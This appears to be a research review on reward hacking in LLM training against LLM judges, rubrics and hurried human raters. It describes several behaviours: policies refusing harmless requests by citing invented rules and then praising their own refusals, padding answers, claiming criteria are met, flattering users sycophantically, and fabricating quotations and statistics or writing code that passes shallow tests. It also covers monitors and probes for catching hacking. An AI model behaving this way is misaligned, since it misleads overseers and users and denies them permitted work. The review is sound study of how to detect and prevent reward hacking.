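A proof checker can't grade a short story or advice about ibuprofen, so developers usually use an LLM judge for such answers. The judge gives either one overall score or a separate verdict on each criterion in a rubric. With an overall score, the judge can reward features that have little to do with quality. A rubric reduces this problem, but the policy then gets no reward for qualities the rubric omits.

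### Length, position and tone

LLM judges have preferences that a policy might exploit. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists several from earlier research, including preferences for longer answers, answers in a particular position, text from models related to the judge, and a confident tone even when the content is wrong.

Some of these preferences may have weakened. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with verdicts from human experts. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, or practically zero. The order of the answers still affected some judges. A judge that sees each pair in both orders and has no preference for a position will pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, but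 Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points and Qwen3 8B by 19.2. These last two judges gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so consistency is weak evidence that a judge is fair.

Position bias mostly adds noise to training, because a policy can't control where its answer appears. Length and tone are within its control, and the evidence on whether judges favor longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues used only one set of grading instructions. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges still preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones.

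A judge's instructions can also lead it to reward wordiness. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. An LLM judge compared each prediction with the line a person had written and gave it a score out of 2, based on how well it matched that line's meaning and how much of its information it covered.

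During training, the average score rose to about 1.4, and to about 1.8 for a version that reasoned before answering. Two annotators then chose between predicted and real lines without knowing which was which. They preferred the original model's line in 36.5% of comparisons, but never preferred a line from either judge-trained model. Although the test used only 100 samples, the drop is too large to be chance. Training on the human lines without a judge raised the share from 36.5% to 47.25%. The judge-trained models had become wordy and overly accommodating, with needless affirmations and irrelevant details. Neither of the judge's criteria directly penalised extra text, and more text could cover more of the reference.

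### Fooling the judge and the yardstick

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold standard instead of people. It scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of these scores.

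Some of the judges learned to give a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning and then practised through reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

where *s* is the gold standard's score and *ŝ* the judge's. Being off by three points costs 9/81, or about 0.11, and being off by the maximum of nine costs the whole reward.

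The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The gold standard graded the policies' answers to 1,000 requests not used in training.

Every policy trained against an immediate judge ended up hacking it. The judge's score climbed, usually to the maximum of 9, while the gold standard's score eventually fell. With larger judges, the gold standard's score peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

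The policies trained against reasoning judges received far higher gold scores, which rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. One of these policies, which started from Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse harmless requests. It cited an invented rule against the request, then added a glowing assessment of its own refusal, arranged to look as if it came after the end of the answer. The policy did this consistently in the roughly 100 outputs that the researchers inspected.

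The researchers had seen similar tricks in preliminary runs, so the judge's instructions already included safeguards against them. When they added rules against this specific pattern, gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. In this test, GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. The Llama policy won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5, but 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, won 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. One of its tricks was to make up extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's.

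Policies trained against reasoning judges fooled the gold standard only when those judges had been trained to imitate its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the scores alone, the policies again fooled only the training judge. Accuracy can't explain the difference, because an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on scores alone agreed with the gold standard as well as a 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated its reasoning (86.0 and 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement).

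A judge that imitates the gold standard's reasoning probably also picks up its weaknesses, so the same trick works on both. This would also fit Raychev and colleagues' experiment with stories, where the gold judge, which gave immediate verdicts, usually preferred policies trained against judges that did the same. A high gold score may therefore mean that the policy has found a weakness the two judges share. In the experiment with refusals, people discovered that this had happened only by reading the outputs.

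Liu and colleagues also gave an immediate judge a rubric for each request, written by gpt-oss-120b. The rubric raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold standard from 42 to 61, and a trained judge's from 88 to 90. Policies trained against the judge with the rubric still hacked it.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

With a rubric, developers can see why an answer scored well. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) distinguish systems that apply fixed principles to every prompt from those that write a rubric for each one. Other systems revise the criteria as the policy changes.

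In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward for an answer is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where *w_k* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g_k* is 1 if the judge thinks the criterion describes the answer and 0 otherwise. Desirable features have positive weights and undesirable ones negative weights. The answer earns points for having the former and avoiding the latter, and the result always lies between 0 and 1.

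Suppose a user who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks about ibuprofen, and the policy replies: "Ask your pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure." A small rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Correct verdict | Lenient verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and can harm the kidneys | 3 | 0 | 1 |
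| Tells the user to stop taking the tablets | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The reply mentions blood pressure but not the kidneys, so it doesn't meet the second criterion. The correct reward is (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7. A lenient judge that accepts one fact out of two gives (5 + 3 + 2)/10, or 1.0. A better reply that also mentioned the kidneys would get 1.0 too, so training would not reinforce adding the kidney warning.

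### Credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured how often a policy learns to earn such undeserved credit. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rechecked the verdicts but had no influence on training.

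Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of science criteria, judged by the panel's majority verdict. gpt-oss-120b wrongly credited about 5% and 6%, respectively.

To separate what the policy was learning from what it could already do, the researchers looked only at criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected:

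$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here *N* is 1 for a newly credited criterion, *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and *w* is its weight. If the judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 20, and the whole panel rejects 13 of that weight, the rate is 65%.

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts, so by the end most of the apparent progress was undeserved credit. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on science prompts, with no upward trend. It could still rise with longer or harder training, since policies eventually learned to fool the same judge model in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

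The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in 53,447 cases and grouped the descriptions:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the judge settled for some of them, as in the ibuprofen example.
- In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer never stated, often because it could be inferred.
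- In 29%, the judge accepted a loose match, such as a related concept or a passage on the right general topic.

These proportions barely changed during training. The policy learned to produce more of the same errors, so a developer could look for them in the judge's verdicts before training starts. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones should help with the most common type of error.

The researchers tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

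They also propose a warning sign that doesn't need another judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers then compare how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(y\,|\,x) - \log \pi(y\,|\,x,\text{rubric})\big]$$

The logarithms are averaged over the words of each answer. A Δ close to zero means that the policy has learned to write much as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising long after both had peaked, so a developer could have used Δ to decide when to stop. But Δ compares the policy with the same policy following the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

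### What a rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward a bad answer. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The answer gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name of the capital.

Such gaps also affected the medical policy trained with the strong judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The three frontier models rated its answers better than the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but rated the original model's answers better on 78.4% when they did not.

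On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Length bias is unlikely to explain why the judges preferred the original model, because LLM judges with this bias usually favour longer answers, and training made the answers much longer.

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things that should be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong, bloated or misleading. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to 42.5%,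 while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. As answers got longer, they also contained more false claims.

This evidence is correlational, and the researchers didn't test the explanation by retraining the policy with better-balanced rubrics. Using the strong judge instead of the weak one roughly halved the loss of overall quality but didn't eliminate it. The good HealthBench result isn't conclusive either, because HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and 76% of their weight rewards responses for including something.

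### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known bias at a time. Their reward was

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where *J*_clean is an LLM judge's ordinary rubric score, and *b* is 1 if a second judge detects the planted feature and 0 otherwise. An answer with a clean score of 0.4 and the feature beats one with a clean score of 0.8 without it. Because the researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, they could see when the policy started chasing the bonus.

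The researchers planted four biases, which favored particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing and explicit self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with each bias on two sets of prompts, one for instruction following and one from HealthBench. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings on the instruction-following prompts and the format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that the policy produced these too rarely to learn from the bonus, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a trick must first occur often enough to earn rewards.

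| Prompts | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Hacking starts at step | Benchmark score | Score after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
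| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it was more common in bad answers. On both sets of prompts, hacking started later when the ratio was lower. Good answers get higher clean scores, so a feature that tends to accompany them spreads more easily than one that tends to accompany bad answers. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the order stayed the same when the researchers varied the size of the bonus.

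Once hacking started, the planted feature usually became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps. The format spread more slowly, probably because it was harder to produce. Even when prompted for it directly, the policy got the format right only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

All six hacked policies did worse on the benchmark for their own task than a policy trained with the clean judge. But the instruction-following policy that had learned to praise itself scored higher on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, with 10.5 compared with 8.5 after clean training. This LLM-judged benchmark also failed to show that the policy had become worse at its task.

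Reading the outputs over time works better. An agent the researchers built to look for changes in a training log, without access to the clean scores, estimated when hacking started with an average error of 20 steps. Two monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

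Self-praise can also emerge without anyone deliberately rewarding it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy trained with rubrics increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had asked for. The judge could still give these answers high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers had a judge regrade the answers and quote the passage that met each content criterion, and they removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. This should also catch content that a judge merely inferred, but it can't catch false statements, because the judge can quote those too.

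### Goblins in ChatGPT

Training also gave a commercial product an unintended preference for particular words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The words mostly appeared in harmless metaphors, so the company wasn't very concerned at first. Both words became even more common with GPT-5.4.

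OpenAI traced the creature words to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for outputs with those words, which nobody had intended. OpenAI doesn't explain how the reward was computed, so it is unclear whether an LLM judge was responsible.

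The habit also spread to conversations where training had never rewarded it. During training, mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI thinks that reusing model outputs as training examples reinforced the habit. The examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the investigation also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

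OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company also added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress those words. The effects of a reward that slightly favoured confident wrong answers could spread in the same way and would be much harder to notice than goblins, which are easy to search for.

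### Changing the rubric

A policy may exploit whatever stays fixed in the reward, so one remedy is to improve the rubric before training starts. In *RubricArmor*, one model tries to write an answer that gets full marks despite a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In tests on pairs of answers where the better one was known, scoring with the final rubrics identified it 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. Policies trained with the final rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. However, the method can only repair gaps that the first model finds, and a policy may still find others during training.

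Another remedy is to vary the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the gold standard.

Dropping criteria at random doesn't change which answers score best on average, but it makes some rewards less reliable. Let δ_k be the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion *k* and the average verdict for that prompt. If each criterion is dropped with probability *f*, the answer's lead over the group has

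$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With *f* = 0.5, both have an average lead of 2, but the variance of the lead is 4 for the first and 1 for the second, because the first loses its whole lead half the time. Broad improvements therefore give a steadier signal than a trick that satisfies one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

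Dropout had a limited benefit. Without it, the gold score of an 8-billion-parameter policy on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. Late in training, the score was 7 points higher on average with dropout. On medical questions, the advantage was 2 points. Peak scores hardly changed, so dropout mainly helps a developer who trains for too long. Dropping 60% of the criteria did more harm than good, as did giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers.

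Many rubrics also contain redundant criteria. If two criteria both reward clear structure, dropping each criterion independently with a probability of one half removes both only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes the whole reward for structure half the time, and this improved gold scores further in both fields and at all three model sizes.

Developers can also add criteria in response to what the policy does. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, updates its rubrics during training because a fixed rubric can't adapt to new evidence or behaviour. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) explains that these updates include negative rules for tricks that appear during training.

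But a judge has to recognise a trick before anyone can write a rule against it. A second method, *CARE* (Contrastive Anchor-based Rubric Evolution, unrelated to the method for combining judges' scores), has GPT-4.1 write a good answer in advance. At each step, the judge compares this answer with the policy's highest-scoring answer, the one most likely to contain a trick. If the judge finds a trick, it rewrites the exploited criterion or adds a new one with a veto, so any answer that violates it gets a reward of zero. If it finds none, it turns the most important difference in quality into a new or sharper criterion.

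In tests with 7-billion-parameter policies, *CARE* was the only method whose win rate against GPT-4.1's answers kept improving throughout 300 training steps. The method needs a good answer to compare with, which may not exist for tasks that are difficult even for the best models. The win rates also came from a single LLM judge, Gemini 3 Pro. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, an LLM judge gave excellent scores, but the researchers found that the scores were misleading when they read the answers.

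## Human evaluators and convincing wrong answers

Liu and colleagues discovered the invented refusals by reading about 100 outputs themselves. The trick was crude enough for a person to recognise. A made-up statistic in a fluent argument is much harder to spot, especially for someone with three minutes to check it against a long article.

### What hurried readers go by

Many ratings that companies use to train and compare models come from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on each comparison. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that such raters miss subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are long, sound assertive or agree with the user. Programmers in a pilot study also took shortcuts, testing each program with an average of 2.4 simple inputs and avoiding complicated ones, such as very large numbers.

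A reward model picks up these habits because it learns only from people's choices. Suppose a rater compares two replies about ibuprofen and prefers the one that confidently cites a trial that never took place. The data record that preference, but not whether the rater looked up the trial or just liked the tone. The reward model learns to give high scores to whatever features the preferred replies have in common. More ratings would average out careless slips, but not a shortcut that most raters share.

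The best-studied of these shortcuts is a preference for agreement. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as confirming a user's false belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) found this behaviour in five AI assistants, all trained partly on human feedback. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. These assistants are long out of date, but the study also examined the human ratings used to train such models.

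"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as politeness and truthfulness, and then used the features to predict which answer people had preferred. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The preference for answers that did so was mild, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

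Sharma and colleagues tested 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that confirmed the misconception higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because these corrections said little more than "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me". Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

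Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The false answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. But heavy optimisation against a reward model also selects for this kind of persuasive text, so the test is relevant to training.

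### How training enlarges a mild preference

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the policy biased its feedback on users' work more towards what they wanted to hear and repeated more of their mistakes. Using the same reward model for best-of-*n* selection from a different policy reduced some kinds of sycophancy. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be the only cause.

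Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases it. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(*R*/β), where *R* is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the simplest case, agreeing with the user's false belief adds a fixed bonus *b* to the reward and nothing else matters. If the starting policy agrees a share *p* of the time, the trained policy agrees

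$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{b/\beta}}{p\,e^{b/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

of the time. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer in 56% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a bonus of log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. If the policy starts out agreeing 20% of the time, it will agree 24% of the time when β is 1, but 74% of the time when β is 0.1. The raters' preference is the same in both cases, but a weaker penalty lets the policy go much further in satisfying it.

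Real rewards also vary among the agreeing answers, and a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 19 in 20 agreeing answers score 0 and the other is eloquent enough to score 4. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing answers average 0.2. When β is 2, the average multiplier is 1.65 for corrections and 1.32 for agreeing answers, so sycophancy declines. When β is 1, the multipliers are 2.72 and 3.68, so sycophancy increases. A developer who compared only the average scores would expect training to reduce sycophancy in both cases.

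Shapira and colleagues found that rewards in their experiments often favoured agreement, and that this predicted how the policy's behaviour would change. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from making a policy more sycophantic. Such a penalty should help with a bias that developers already know about and can detect, but not with shortcuts they haven't noticed.

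### Testing approval against an answer key

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with hidden answer keys to test whether training can unintentionally teach a policy to fool people.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, had to choose one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

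Both tasks used training rewards meant to resemble human approval. For QuALITY, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on earlier arguments about the same kind of question, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For APPS, there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so the policy received a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. This reward matched the verdicts of programmers in the pilot study fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

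The researchers then had people judge the policies' outputs on 250 questions per task. For QuALITY, they hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question, while a careful reading would take about 15. For APPS, 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. The researchers had already screened out careless applicants and those who blindly agreed with the model.

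| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

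Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. On QuALITY, the evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after training. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The errors also weren't limited to a few gullible people, since the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task and reward. The programming result is the least certain statistically because it comes from only 10 people (*p* = 0.049).

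Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. These policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. On QuALITY, this reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not reward better arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This control shows that whether reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing depends on the reward.

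### What the convincing wrong answers looked like

The QuALITY policy made up evidence both before and after training, but training made that evidence more believable. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The original policy wrongly answered that publishers would receive more money, and argued in general terms. The trained policy gave the same wrong answer but supported it with invented quotations full of figures, including a supposed gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

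Real quotations could mislead people too. In one story, the rulers of Earth are robots, but the original and trained policies both answered that they were an alien race and quoted the story to support this. An evaluator noticed that the original policy's quotation didn't support its answer, but accepted the trained policy's quotation. The original policy's arguments also sometimes began in favor of one answer and ended in favor of the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their errors in reasoning were subtler.

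The trained programming policy learned to get past the checks that people usually make. Its wrong programs sometimes passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though the policy had never seen those tests. The original policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one case, the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests and the original policy's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator caught the error in the original policy's program and missed the one in the trained policy's.

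Wrong programs also became harder to read after training, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. These programs contained fewer of the errors that programmers look for first. In one problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give every customer change. The original policy's program looked up the banknotes of earlier customers without checking that there were any, and the evaluator noticed. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it didn't have this flaw and passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

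Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem automatically with a probe, a small classifier that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the policy that had learned from ordinary rewards to mislead people.

### The missing story

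In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this effect may come from faults in the training set-up. They had planned to build on the experiment, but found in its code that both QuALITY reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, never the story. Without the story, a reward model can assess whether an argument sounds convincing but has almost no way to check whether it is true.

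The policy also received little of the story, because the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged that about 88% did not. A policy that answered the other 12% correctly and guessed on the rest would be right about 56% of the time. This one started at about 52%, so its accuracy had little room to improve, whatever the reward.

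Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model, in which the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in much longer texts, gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before it answered. This time both the reward and accuracy rose, with accuracy going from 49% to about 72%.

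Chandna and colleagues also ran the new model and prompts with the story withheld again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference in learning. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the older model or its prompts. They didn't test which of the two was responsible.

They also didn't repeat the human study, the runs with the task-specific reward model or the programming runs. The task-specific model has the same fault, since it never saw the story either. In the programming runs, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

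In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model. They argued that a judge without the text imitates realistic supervision, because people in a hurry can't check a long text for every answer, and that earlier debate experiments had similarly restricted what judges could read. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they had never rewarded the policy for deceiving people or prompted it to do so. Chandna and colleagues object that judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the paper never explained the restriction. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, so readers had no reason to notice the restriction.

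The reply justifies limiting the judge's information better than it justifies limiting the policy's. Hurried raters are common, but a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to hide most of the text from the model that has to answer. The training judge also had less access to the passage than the people it was supposed to imitate, who could search it for three minutes. The QuALITY experiment therefore doesn't show how often ordinary training produces misleading arguments, and the missing text probably accounts for much of the effect's size.

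The human results still matter because the critique doesn't contradict what the evaluators did. A policy trained against a judge that couldn't check its claims learned to write arguments that also fooled people who were able to check them. Developers sometimes use judges with this limitation, for example when raters compare answers about documents they haven't read. The critique affects the programming result less, although the reward in that experiment came from a deliberately weak pair of tests.

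The repaired run also leaves open whether the new policy would mislead people. The policy was still wrong about 28% of the time, and nobody measured whether its wrong answers had become more convincing. Higher accuracy limits the judge-truth gap, which can't exceed the share of wrong answers. But the false-positive rate on those answers could have risen as much as in the original study, or not at all. To find out, evaluators would have to judge wrong answers from before and after the repaired training.

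### Approval from ChatGPT's users

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial products, but with user feedback, which they distinguish from paid annotators' judgments. Users usually rate answers to their own questions, so they have more reason than annotators do to reward a reply that pleases them.

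OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

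Before OpenAI released the update, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call" and said that such concerns could block future releases even when the numbers look good.

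In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". A user who enjoys being told to quit a job may press thumbs-up long before finding out whether the advice was good.

The episode is weaker evidence about training than an experiment would be. OpenAI published no figures for approval or accuracy, and the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. The company thinks that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to cause the problem. Still, users and expert testers reached different conclusions during the same pre-release process, and the experts' vague unease proved a better guide than the users' approval.

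### Persuasion and accuracy

A model can win approval by changing people's minds as well as by agreeing with them, as in sycophancy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how persuasion affects the accuracy of models' claims. Almost 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political position before and after discussing the issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. An AI system with web search checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims, and its ratings correlated 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

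Part of the study closely resembles best-of-*n* selection against a judge. The researchers trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For open-weight Llama models, this selection moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning the same models on successful conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points, with no clear gain in persuasion.

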